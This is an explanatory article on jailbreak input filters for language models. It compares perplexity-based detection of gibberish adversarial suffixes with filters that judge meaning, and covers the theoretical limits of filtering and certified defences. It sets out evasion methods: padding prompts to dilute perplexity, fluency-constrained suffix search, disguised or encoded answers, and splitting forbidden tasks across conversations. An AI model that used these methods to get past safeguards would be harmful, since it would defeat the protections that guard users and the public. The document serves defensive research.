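# Should input filters for AI models read meaning or flag unnatural text?

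## How input filters work and which attacks they were built to stop

An input filter checks a prompt before an AI model answers it. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the training leaves gaps. A jailbreak is a prompt that exploits one of these gaps to get the model to produce what its safeguards should have prevented. Companies that run language models and image generators use input filters as a second defense.

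Some input filters measure only how unnatural a prompt's text looks, while others try to judge what the prompt means. Designers built the unnatural-text filters to stop attacks in which a program searches for a string that gets the model to stop refusing. These strings are usually gibberish. But many jailbreaks are in fluent English, and whether a filter needs to understand a prompt depends largely on how well attackers can write fluent jailbreaks.

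### Where a check can sit

An input filter examines only the prompt, so its decision is in effect a guess about how the model would respond. But a blocked prompt never reaches the model, so the company spends nothing on an answer.

An output classifier checks the text or images a model produces. It can flag forbidden instructions whether the prompt that led to them was a clever story or a line of nonsense. An exchange classifier checks the prompt and answer together, which helps when neither shows much sign of harm on its own.

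*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with one classifier for the model's input and another for its output. The output classifier scores the answer every few characters as the model writes it, and the system cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. This check alone counters many well-known attacks, including gibberish prompts found by automated search. But a user can first agree on a code with the model, and a classifier that reads only the coded answer can miss the harm in it. Anthropic's researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

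Suspicious text can come from the user or from material that the model fetches while working, such as an email in which an outsider may have planted instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's Gemini models, discusses a filter for this fetched material.

### Why automated search produces gibberish

Language models split text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name might take four. The model processes a prompt token by token and, at each point, computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking the next token using those probabilities.

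In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (July 2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used those probabilities to attack the models. They left a forbidden request in plain words and had a program search for an adversarial suffix, a string to add to the end of the request. The program rated each candidate only by how probable it made an answer that opened by agreeing. A model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to give the harmful content, so the search never had to specify that content. A jailbreak found by automated search like this is called an optimized attack.

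The score gave candidate strings no credit for grammar, sense, or connection with the request. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> strings of twenty tokens, and a person would recognize almost none of them as a sentence. A search guided by the model's response has no reason to stop at a readable one. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) likewise explains that the suffixes have no concrete meaning because no term in the objective constrains fluency. Attackers also had little to gain from making an attack inconspicuous because, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, no human inspects the prompt on its way to the model.

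The 2023 suffixes worked well. The researchers used 25 harmful requests to find one suffix for each of two small open models. The suffix for Vicuna-7B succeeded on 98% of new requests to that model, and the one for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 84%. Suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial models whose inner workings the researchers could not see. When they tried several suffixes per request and counted any success, they reached 87% on GPT-3.5 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. *LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original search never succeeded against gpt-oss-20B, a newer open model from OpenAI, but succeeded 80% of the time against the older Mistral-7B.

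The gibberish comes from the search and has little to do with harm. *ADAPT* (2026) reports the same mixture of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments when researchers use this search harmlessly, to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, searched for strings that would make a model continue as if it had read an ordinary sentence. For a sentence about a boy named Tom playing in the grass, the search returned a jumble that included a squeak, bananas, a goat, jazz and dancers. These strings relied heavily on tokens that are rare in the training data, and their tokens were spread more evenly over the vocabulary than those in human writing. On a scale where 1 means every token is equally common, the searched prompts for one small model scored 0.90 and the ordinary sentences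 0.71.

Text that looks like noise to a person may still carry meaning for a model. Zou and colleagues noticed that a few of their suffixes contained half-readable phrases that roughly asked for the agreeing opening that the search was meant to produce. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a search to turn harmless passages into strings that people cannot read, then asked seven models questions about them. The five models that were not used in the search answered 80% of simple questions correctly, compared with 98% for the plain passages and 54% for passages with shuffled words and stray symbols. On arithmetic stories, the figures were 54%, 88% and 27%. The search rewarded recoverable meaning, so the result does not carry over directly to adversarial suffixes. It does show that models can recover meaning from some text that people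 cannot read, so a filter built from a language model might get more out of gibberish than its designers would.

### Jailbreaks in ordinary language

A semantic jailbreak is fluent text that works through its meaning or framing. The user might present a request as fiction, give the model a character to play, or spread a goal over several messages, each harmless by itself. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines a semantic jailbreak as a natural-language prompt that is about as predictable as ordinary text and contains no short stretch whose removal would make the attack fail.

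An adversarial suffix is an odd string added to a request, so a filter can look for it. Some defences try deleting the end of a prompt to see whether a plain harmful request remains. In a semantic jailbreak, the attack runs through the whole text, so there is no odd part to find. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) showed this early on in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, where they compared machine-made suffixes with 79 jailbreaks written by people and found that the human-written ones had perplexity much like that of regular text.

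### Measuring how surprising a text is

The score in question is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Take a single token first. If the model gave it a probability p, its surprise is −log p, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a one-in-twenty chance carries about 3 nats of surprise. A chance of one in 8,100 gives about 9. Perplexity averages the surprise over all n tokens of the text and undoes the logarithm:

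PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among twenty equally likely tokens. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity is above a threshold. The model that measures perplexity can be small; Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, which dates from 2019. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* notes that the check may add almost no computation if the probabilities come from the model that will answer the prompt anyway.

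A filter that measures perplexity over a whole prompt can miss an adversarial suffix if enough ordinary text comes before it. Suppose a 20-token request has a mean surprise of 3 nats per token, and an attacker adds a 20-token suffix with a mean of 9. The mean over all 40 tokens is 6 nats, so the perplexity is exp(6), or about 403, well above that of ordinary prose. If the same suffix instead follows 400 tokens of predictable text averaging 2.5 nats, the mean is (400 × 2.5 + 20 × 9) / 420 = 2.81 nats, and the perplexity is about 17.

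To keep padding from diluting the score, a windowed perplexity filter computes perplexity over short stretches of the prompt and keeps the highest value. Any 10-token window inside the suffix still has a perplexity of exp(9), about 8,100, however much padding comes before it. Jain and colleagues cut the prompt into consecutive chunks, which works as long as one chunk falls entirely within the suffix. A 10-token suffix that straddles two chunks could leave each of them half ordinary, with a mean of 5.75 nats and a perplexity near 314. Mura and colleagues avoid this by sliding the window along one token at a time. They also found that suffixes of about 25 tokens, placed after templates of about 500, passed a whole-prompt filter freely, but 10-token windows often caught them.

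*Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues) labels each token as ordinary or adversarial and penalises each switch between labels, which favours one continuous suspicious run over scattered odd words. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that counts characters per token and needs no language model. A string gets its own token only if it was frequent in the tokenizer's training data, so enciphered text breaks into more and shorter tokens than the plain version.

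All of these methods flag unusual text, much of which is harmless. Alon and Kamfonas found high perplexity in program code, mathematical expressions, misspelled English and non-English words, particularly in very short prompts. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* adds web addresses to the list. Checking text in windows may produce more false positives, since one strange line could get a long, harmless document flagged.

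### Filters that judge meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers with which a model represents the content of a text or image. Texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where u · v multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have no direction in common. An embedding-distance check stores the embedding of a forbidden concept and flags any prompt or image that comes too close to it. The same idea serves image generators, where the prompt and the picture can both have embeddings.

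Closeness of this kind mostly reflects subject matter. A question about treating a poisoning victim and a question about poisoning someone share most of their vocabulary, so they may well land near each other and be hard for a filter to separate. Training a classifier on embeddings of known attacks and harmless prompts is a more flexible method. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the documentation for a toolkit that developers can add to their chatbots, describes one such classifier alongside perplexity checks on the beginning and end of a prompt. NVIDIA warns that the perplexity checks will raise many more false alarms on code and on languages other than English.

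A guard model is a separate model trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. It is often a language model itself, so it can consider who is asking for what, and in what setting. Its quality depends heavily on its training examples. Many makers sort these by topic, such as violence or cyber abuse, but *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that each topic contains both harmful and legitimate requests. Its designers wrote a "constitution" before generating any training examples. For every kind of behaviour to block, the rules also list related uses to allow: defensive analysis, legal and historical discussion, support for victims, and journalism. Sharma and colleagues had taken much the same approach to chemical weapons, with rules that forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals but expressly permit high-school chemistry. They then translated and paraphrased their examples to teach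 their classifiers to recognise the same request in many forms.

### What the test scores mean

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that get the forbidden result. With a filter in place, an attempt succeeds only if the prompt passes the filter and the model then complies, so a low rate may be due more to the model's refusals than to the filter. The rate also depends on what counts as complying. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt by the model at the harmful task. Pratap and colleagues used another model to judge compliance and had three people check a sample of its judgments.

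The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that a filter flags. A stricter threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more ordinary users. Mura and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that 0.5% of harmless prompts would exceed it. Because attacks are rare in most traffic, even a rate this low can make most flags wrong. If 100 of a million prompts were attacks, a filter with that rate would flag about 5,000 harmless prompts, and even if it caught every attack, only about one flag in fifty would be correct.

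AUROC, which does not depend on a choice of threshold, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The result depends on which harmless prompts are used. If they are all short questions in tidy English, gibberish stands out and nearly any perplexity filter will score well. To avoid this, *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses harmless prompts in its main test that are not systematically less perplexing than the attacks, then makes the task harder with harmless prompts that are more perplexing. Technical documentation and multilingual text would be everyday examples of such harmless but perplexing prompts.

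Tests of input filters differ most in whether the attacker adapts to the filter. A fixed attack set is a collection of prompts assembled without reference to the filter being tested. Pratap and colleagues used one with 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources. There is little hope for a filter that fails against prompts already in circulation, but stopping them is weaker evidence that a filter works. An adaptive attacker knows about the filter and changes the attack to defeat it. Against a perplexity filter, the obvious change is to add a fluency constraint, which requires the search for attack prompts to produce text that reads as natural. Jain and colleagues tested this as early as 2023 by adding a second score for low perplexity to the search.

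Jain and colleagues distinguish attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model and filter, while a gray-box attacker cannot see key parts such as the filter. They thought the gray-box case more realistic for commercial services. Zou and colleagues were more pessimistic about detectors in general. They wrote that such detectors had "universally failed" in image recognition, because attackers searched for inputs that fooled the detector and the model at once. Text may be harder to attack than images, since a program can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a token outright.

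### Unnatural is not the same as harmful

Whether a prompt reads naturally and whether it aims at harm are separate facts about it, and all four combinations occur.

| Prompt | Text | Aim | Filter for unnatural text | Filter for meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks why governments banned chemical weapons | Natural | Harmless | Passes it, correctly | May flag it because of the topic |
| A programmer pastes a long error log and asks what went wrong | Unnatural | Harmless | May flag it | Passes it, correctly |
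| A user hides a forbidden request inside a well-written story | Natural | Harmful | Passes it, wrongly | Can flag it, if it recognizes the aim |
| A program has turned an entire forbidden request into gibberish | Unnatural | Harmful | Flags it, correctly | May find nothing forbidden in it |

In each row, one kind of filter can be right where the other is wrong. In practice, both may catch an optimized attack, because it usually keeps the forbidden request in plain words before the suffix, where a guard model can read it. The case in the last row is still possible, because Melamed and colleagues showed, using harmless sentences, that a string can be entirely gibberish and affect a model much as the original sentence did.

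The choice between a filter that reads meaning and one that flags unnatural text depends partly on a company's ordinary traffic. A coding assistant receives error logs all day, so a filter that flags them would be a nuisance. The same filter might cause few problems for a customer-service bot that handles short questions in one language. The choice also depends on whether attacks succeed less often or take more effort when attackers replace gibberish with a fluent story. If neither is true, a filter for unnatural text stops only the attackers who don't know about it.

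## What theory says a filter can detect

Every input filter reduces a prompt to a measurement and bases its decision on that. A perplexity filter reduces it to a single number. If attacks and harmless prompts often produce the same number, no threshold will tell them apart. Probability theory gives an upper limit on how well any rule using only that number can perform.

### The overlap bound

Let P be the distribution of the measurement over attacks and Q its distribution over harmless prompts. A filter amounts to a set A of values that it flags, so its detection rate is P(A) and its false-alarm rate is Q(A). For every possible A,

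P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions. It is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they have no value in common. The bound holds because the gap is largest when the filter flags exactly the values that are more common among attacks than among harmless prompts. Any other value adds at least as much to the false-alarm rate as to the detection rate. The largest gap is therefore the sum of all the positive differences P(x) − Q(x). Both distributions add up to 1, so the positive and negative differences balance, and the positive ones make up half the sum of the absolute differences.

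Here is an invented example with perplexity sorted into four bands.

| Perplexity | Harmless prompts | Gibberish attacks | Fluent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 0% | 45% |
| Medium | 35% | 5% | 35% |
| High | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Very high | 3% | 80% | 5% |

For the gibberish attacks, the positive differences are 3 and 77 points, so the distance is 0.80. A filter that flags the top two bands catches 95% of these attacks with a false-alarm rate of 15%. The 80-point gap between those rates is the largest the bound allows. If 15% is too high for a company, it can flag only the top band, which still catches 80% of the attacks with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

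For the fluent attacks, the distance is 0.05. The filter that caught 95% of the gibberish now catches 20%, while still flagging 15% of harmless prompts. If the company can accept a false-alarm rate of only 1%, it will catch at most 6% of fluent attacks, whatever rule it applies to these scores. The bound also limits AUROC to at most ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.98 for the gibberish and about 0.55 for the fluent attacks.

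Attackers choose P, and they can move it toward Q by constraining their attacks to be fluent. They can also overshoot. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, padded their attacks with so much predictable text that nearly all had lower perplexity than any ordinary prompt in the test. They concluded that no classifier using perplexity or length could stop the attack. That seems too strong for this set of prompts. The two groups hardly overlapped, so a rule that also flagged unusually low perplexity would have caught most of the attacks. But an attacker who learned of such a rule could use less padding to bring the perplexity into the ordinary range.

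### What the whole text adds

Perplexity can be computed from the text, so any rule that uses only perplexity is also a rule about the text, but not every rule about the text can be based on perplexity alone. The distance between attacks and harmless prompts as whole texts is therefore at least as large as the distance between their perplexities, and it can be much larger. For example, a hundred questions about baking and a hundred fluent requests for help with a burglary could be matched so that the two lists have exactly the same perplexities. The distance between the lists would then be 0 when measured by perplexity but 1 when measured by text, because no text is on both lists, and a person could easily sort them. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts* deliberately brings its main test closer to this case.

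That leaves room for a filter that reads meaning, but a real guard model may not be one. It too reduces the prompt to features, and those features can overlap. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard, an open guard model that flagged only 26% of a set of mildly worded harmful requests. The researchers compared the guard's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for mild and blunt versions of other requests, and used the average difference as a direction of "explicitness." They then shifted the activations for the original mild requests along that direction, without changing the text. Shifting them by half the average distance between mild and blunt raised the flag rate to 91%, while a random shift of the same size left it between 26% and 28%. With a direction derived from 450 harmless prompts instead, half the distance still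 gave 70% and the full distance 96%. The guard apparently responds in large part to bluntness, which an attacker can remove by rewording the request.

Overlap can also come from harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The detector in *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses changes in a model's uncertainty from layer to layer. It did well when the harmless prompts were routine requests to an assistant, but worse when they came from the JailbreakBench test set. Those harmless prompts were closer to the attacks and included fiction about controlled drugs and questions about crime.

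### Identical texts, different intentions

If a nurse and a poisoner use the same words to ask how much of a certain drug is lethal, the distance between their prompts is zero, even measured over the whole text. A filter that has only the text as input must pass both, block both, or block each with the same probability.

When harmless and malicious people send the same text, a filter that sees only the text has to go by how often its senders mean harm. If one sender in 10,000 does, blocking the text turns away 9,999 harmless people to stop one, which may be right for a nerve agent recipe but absurd for a question about painkillers. A better understanding of the text would not help the filter tell these senders apart, but an account's history, a verified profession or earlier messages might.

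*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI agents that pass emails to one another. An instruction planted by an outsider may survive in new wording, while a legitimate reply may quote the planted text in full. In the paper's test, a public classifier that flags text for resembling its source missed 8 of 19 outputs that still carried the instruction's effect (a 58% detection rate) and flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies (a 36% false-alarm rate). The gap between the two rates is about 21 points. The paper also proves that a high AUROC for surface resemblance guarantees nothing in general about AUROC for the behavior that matters. And since two identical transcripts can call for different decisions under different policies, no classifier given only the transcript can get both right.

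Attackers can exploit this by breaking a task into parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who requests the components of a malicious program in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. Each request could have come from an honest programmer. In response, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes that a defense should guarantee a limit on how much forbidden information the answers may leak, and gives a randomized method that stays within it. This makes the model somewhat less useful, because it must also withhold information from people with a good reason to ask.

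### Why checking the output is a different problem

A fluency constraint limits which prompts an attacker can use, but it doesn't change which answers count as success. Attack prompts may come to overlap almost completely with harmless ones while forbidden answers remain as distinct from ordinary answers as before.

Kim and colleagues separate defining an unsafe output from enforcing that definition. Call the truly unsafe outputs D\* and the outputs that the defender's definition covers D̂. An output filter that rejects everything in D̂ can miss only the outputs in D\* that are outside D̂. An input filter can miss those too, and it also has to predict the output from the input.

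To study enforcement alone, Kim and colleagues used an unambiguous definition of an unsafe output, which was any output containing the word "purple." They trained three small models to avoid the word and put a perplexity filter in front of them. The combination stopped every ordinary question and every adversarial suffix that the researchers had not adapted to the filter. It stopped only 0%, 7% and 24% of adapted attacks on the three models, while checking the output for the word would have stopped all of them.

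Real definitions are worse than this one. Kim and colleagues used Google's Perspective tool as an output filter and cut measured toxicity to zero for five models, with no loss on a reading test. This result is circular because the toxicity benchmark also uses Perspective, so the filter and the benchmark share a definition. When they instead filtered with the classifier from HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, it rejected 64% of one model's answers on the reading test, and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8.

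Output checks work best when a defender can list what must not come out. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched answers for known secret values allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense in the study eventually failed. Nobody can write such a list for dangerous chemistry advice, so a classifier has to judge it. The overlap bound applies to that classifier too, here because of the overlap between dangerous advice and harmless chemistry lessons. A user may also ask the model to disguise its answer.

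### What disguise implies for judging meaning

Glukhov and colleagues used disguised answers to prove a limit on filters that judge the meaning of outputs. For any output x that a filter permits and any output y that it forbids, some reversible transformation turns y into x. A user who asks the model to apply that transformation and knows how to reverse it can recover y from x. If reversible rewriting cannot make forbidden content acceptable, the filter should forbid x too. The same argument applies to every permitted output, so the filter must permit every output or none.

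The theorem assumes that the model can carry out any transformation a user specifies. Models make mistakes at this, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that a code interpreter or similar tool could solve the problem. The theorem also assumes that the filter doesn't know which transformations the user knows, and that an output counts as impermissible if it could be a disguised version of impermissible content. Practical filters drop the last assumption. A bread recipe could in principle encode instructions for a weapon, but it almost never does. The theorem shows that a filter can't rule out disguised content with certainty, but it doesn't establish how often a filter will make mistakes.

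It also leaves open whether input filters can work, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, so for prompts they use an older result, Rice's theorem. The theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given nontrivial property. If a prompt contains a program, no filter can always tell whether the program is malicious or how it would disguise the answer. But the theorem assumes idealized machines with unlimited memory, and it only rules out algorithms that are never wrong. Antivirus software faces the same limit and is still useful, though imperfect. An exchange classifier has an advantage here because it checks the answer together with the request for the disguise.

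### Filters with less computing power than the model

The overlap bound assumes no limit on a filter's computing time, but companies want input filters that cost much less to run than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of attack prompts that cause it to produce harmful output, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

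The proof uses the fact that a language model writes by making random choices. Someone with the same model can work backwards from a text to the random bits behind it. In the proof, the attacker replaces those bits with an encrypted harmful request and a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a set amount of computing to solve and that extra processors cannot speed up. The puzzle is to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

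where n is the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes has a shortcut, and the attacker does because the attacker chose them. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, must square r and its successors t times in a row. The encrypted bits look random, so the prompt reads like any other from the same source. The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A much faster filter runs out of time before it can learn that there was a request.

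With unlimited time, a filter could separate these attacks from harmless prompts, because the total variation distance between their distributions can be close to 1. But any filter fast enough to be worth using flags attacks barely more often than it flags harmless prompts. So even when two kinds of text differ greatly, finding the difference may take more computation than a filter can do.

The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues built one for the proof and concede that its behavior may be contrived, but they argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have turned into real ones before. They cite the theft of more than $60 million in 2016 through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed artificial. This precedent is a reason to distrust promises that a filter that uses little compute will work in front of every model, but it doesn't show how often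 such a filter fails when the model wasn't built to unlock hidden requests.

The theorem doesn't cover a filter with as much computing power as the model either. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone who trusted such a filter wouldn't use it in place of the model. A company might still want one, because a model trained only to judge prompts has a narrower job than the model it guards. Two further theorems assume that the target model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. In that case, even a filter that runs longer than the model fails if it cannot break standard cryptography.

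Ball and colleagues extend the method to filters that check both the prompt and the answer. For every model, they construct a second model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can distinguish the second model's harmful answers from the first model's. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the harm in this construction is a secret message that can be decoded only with the standard of harm. The filter has no access to that standard. If it could compute the standard, it could detect the harm directly.

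The objection is strong for ordinary jailbreaks. A person who wants instructions for a weapon needs to be able to read them, so a competent judge could usually recognize them too. The objection is weaker when the harm is hard to see in the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients.

Villa and colleagues also prove that if one system gives helpful answers, a second reliably decides whether answers are harmless, and both withstand a given class of attacks, then the two together are helpful and harmless under those attacks. The theorem justifies building the two parts separately, but it assumes the filter is already secure. They accept that the filter may have to be about as complex as the system it checks.

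### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

Image recognition researchers faced a similar question years earlier. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Labeling these images correctly had proved very hard, and many researchers hoped that just detecting them would be easier. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that it is not much easier.

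Suppose a detector either correctly labels or rejects each image within distance ε of an original. Tramèr turns this detector into a classifier that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of an original. Given an altered image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the original is in range and the detector accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label is correct.

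The search is far too slow to run in practice. But evidence at the time suggested that robust classifiers were limited more by data than by computing, so there was reason to doubt any detector that implied a far better classifier. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers well beyond the best then known. For one detector, the 75% accuracy claimed at a given distance implied a classifier that was also 75% accurate, while the best real one reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

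Applying the theorem to prompts requires a measure of distance under which small changes don't alter a prompt's true label. Counting edited words gives a proper distance, but adding a single "not" can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. A semantic jailbreak may not be a small change to any original prompt. Tramèr left open the case of a visible patch stuck onto an image, because the proof adds two distances and that step fails under the usual measure of patch size. An adversarial suffix is arguably more like a patch than like a faint change to every pixel. The theorem therefore doesn't directly limit jailbreak filters, but it does give a reason to be skeptical when a simple statistic seems to stop every attack in a fixed set.

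### A guarantee and its condition

A filter can be proven to work against one kind of attack on text. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a procedure called erase-and-check. It runs an ordinary safety filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on until it has removed the last d tokens. If the filter flags any of these versions, the procedure flags the prompt.

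Suppose an attacker adds a suffix α of at most d tokens to a harmful request R. One of the shortened versions is then exactly R, so the procedure flags the attack whenever the filter would have flagged R alone. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

detection rate on R + α ≥ detection rate on R, for every α of at most d tokens

The guarantee is the same for a fluent suffix of 20 tokens as for a gibberish one, and it holds against an adaptive attacker who knows everything about the filter. With Llama 2 as the filter, the guaranteed detection rate was 92% on 520 harmful requests. With a small classifier trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 requests. The filter inside doesn't need to be robust, because the guarantee comes from the erasing. Without erasing, suffixes of 20 tokens made the small classifier let every harmful request through.

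More checks mean more chances of a false alarm. With d = 20, the procedure makes 21 checks, and if each had a 1% chance of flagging a harmless prompt, the overall chance of a false alarm could reach 21%. The measured rates were much lower, about 3% with Llama 2 and 2% with the small classifier, on harmless prompts that ChatGPT had written. Some harmless prompts are still bound to be flagged, such as one that quotes a threatening question and then asks in a few words how to report it, because erasing those words leaves only the threatening question.

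Kumar and colleagues extended the guarantee to strings inserted in the middle of a request and to single tokens scattered through it. Checking for scattered tokens soon becomes slow because the procedure must try every combination of erasures. Allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with a hundredth of a second for the filter alone.

In every version, the theorem covers only a harmful request that the filter already recognizes, with at most d tokens added. An attacker can avoid this guarantee by adding more than d tokens, or by rewriting the request so that the prompt no longer contains a plain version of it. Most semantic jailbreaks do one or both. When Pratap and colleagues tested erase-and-check on them, erasing more of the prompt did not change the attack success rate.

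## Perplexity filters tested on fixed attacks and ordinary prompts

The gibberish suffixes of 2023 had far higher perplexity than normal English, and perplexity filters caught nearly all of them. Such filters missed almost every jailbreak that people wrote by hand. They also flagged harmless prompts that looked odd, and how many they flag depends heavily on who is using the model.

### The first measurements

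In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas generated attacks with the search program that Zou and colleagues had published. They ran it on 67 harmful requests to get about 20 suffixes for each, using the small open model Vicuna-7B as the target. The search took 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor and produced 1,407 prompts. Some still contained the placeholder text from which the search starts. Alon and Kamfonas did not count these as attacks because the placeholders had never got past a model's safeguards. Nearly 90% of the prompts had a perplexity above 1,000 under GPT-2, and every real attack scored above 200.

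They also scored about 175,000 harmless prompts, including reading passages with questions, science and logic problems, Python programming instructions, and 6,994 messages people sent to GPT-4. Most prompts in proper English scored low, but a few scored ten times higher than the attacks, so no single threshold could pass those prompts and still stop the suffixes.

Length helped to separate attacks from harmless prompts with extreme perplexity scores. Those harmless prompts were mostly very short, while an attack contains at least a full request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on only perplexity and length in tokens. On prompts held back from training, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people.

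They did not state a false-alarm rate, but one can be worked out from their F<sub>2</sub> scores. F<sub>2</sub> penalizes a missed attack four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F<sub>2</sub> = 5 × caught / (5 × caught + 4 × missed + false alarms)

The classifier scored 99.1% on the machine-made attacks. It caught 355 and missed 4, so its score allows for about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. A plain perplexity threshold of 400, which nearly all the attacks exceeded, scored 87.0%. That implies about 270 false alarms, or 1% of the harmless prompts.

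The classifier's result is excellent, but the test was narrow. The training and test attacks came from the same search program, target model and pool of 67 short requests, so the classifier only had to detect more attacks of the kind it was trained on.

### How much of the pattern comes from averaging

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted perplexity against length on logarithmic scales, the attacks fell along a straight line, with longer attacks having lower perplexity. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines whether this line reflects a property of the attacks or just follows from how perplexity is computed.

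The post first repeats the measurements. Its GPT-2 scores for the human-written jailbreaks differ from the originals by about 0.2%, and a separate collection of published suffix attacks shows the same sloping line. It then produces the line from simulated prompts, using a formula that treats each prompt as r tokens of ordinary request followed by s tokens of strange suffix:

log PPL(prompt) ≈ (r × log PPL(request) + s × log PPL(suffix)) / (r + s)

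The simulated requests average 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10, and the suffixes average 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. With some random variation around these values, the simulated prompts almost exactly overlap the real ones. These four values and an average therefore seem to be enough to explain the line, although the match is judged by eye and the formula assumes that the request has little effect on how predictable the suffix is, which the post admits is a big assumption.

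The formula also shows that a long request lowers the perplexity just as padding does. With the same suffix, the whole prompt has a perplexity of about 1,730 for a request of 14.5 tokens, 440 for 30 tokens, 55 for 100 and 12 for 1,000. Any request longer than about 20 tokens would bring the attack below 1,000, the threshold that worked best in the 2023 study. The post's real data show the same trend. Some of its attack prompts run to almost 2,000 tokens, and at around 1,000 tokens, prompts with a suffix become hard to tell from those without one.

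The suffixes are improbable under a language model, but perplexity varies with prompt length mostly because it is averaged over the whole prompt. The two-feature classifier learned the lengths and perplexities typical of short requests with suffixes of one size, so there is no reason to expect it to recognize the same suffix at the end of a two-page document. A windowed filter would avoid this problem by measuring the perplexity of short stretches of text separately.

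The post suggests another measure, which compares each token's surprise i with the entropy h, the amount of surprise the model expected on average at that point:

S<sub>2</sub> = (i − h) / log |V|

Here |V| is the size of the vocabulary. In ordinary text, surprise and entropy rise and fall together, so S<sub>2</sub> stays near zero. The tokens in the requests typically scored about −0.2 and those in the suffixes about 0.5. The measure might reduce false alarms on text such as lists of names, where surprise and entropy are both high. But the post does not report a false-alarm rate, so the filter is promising but untested.

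### Later tests on gibberish

Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters on five small open models in 2023, using each model to compute the perplexity of its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, the list of harmful requests to which they added suffixes. No plain request could trigger the filter, so any detection was due to the suffix. At most 1% of attacks passed the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none passed the windowed filter.

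Without a filter, the suffixes succeeded on 70% of requests to Falcon-7B-Instruct, 79% to Vicuna-7B and 96% to Guanaco-7B, so these three models gave the filter a meaningful test. The suffixes succeeded on only 4% of requests to ChatGLM-6B and 12% to MPT-7B-Chat, which left the filter little to stop.

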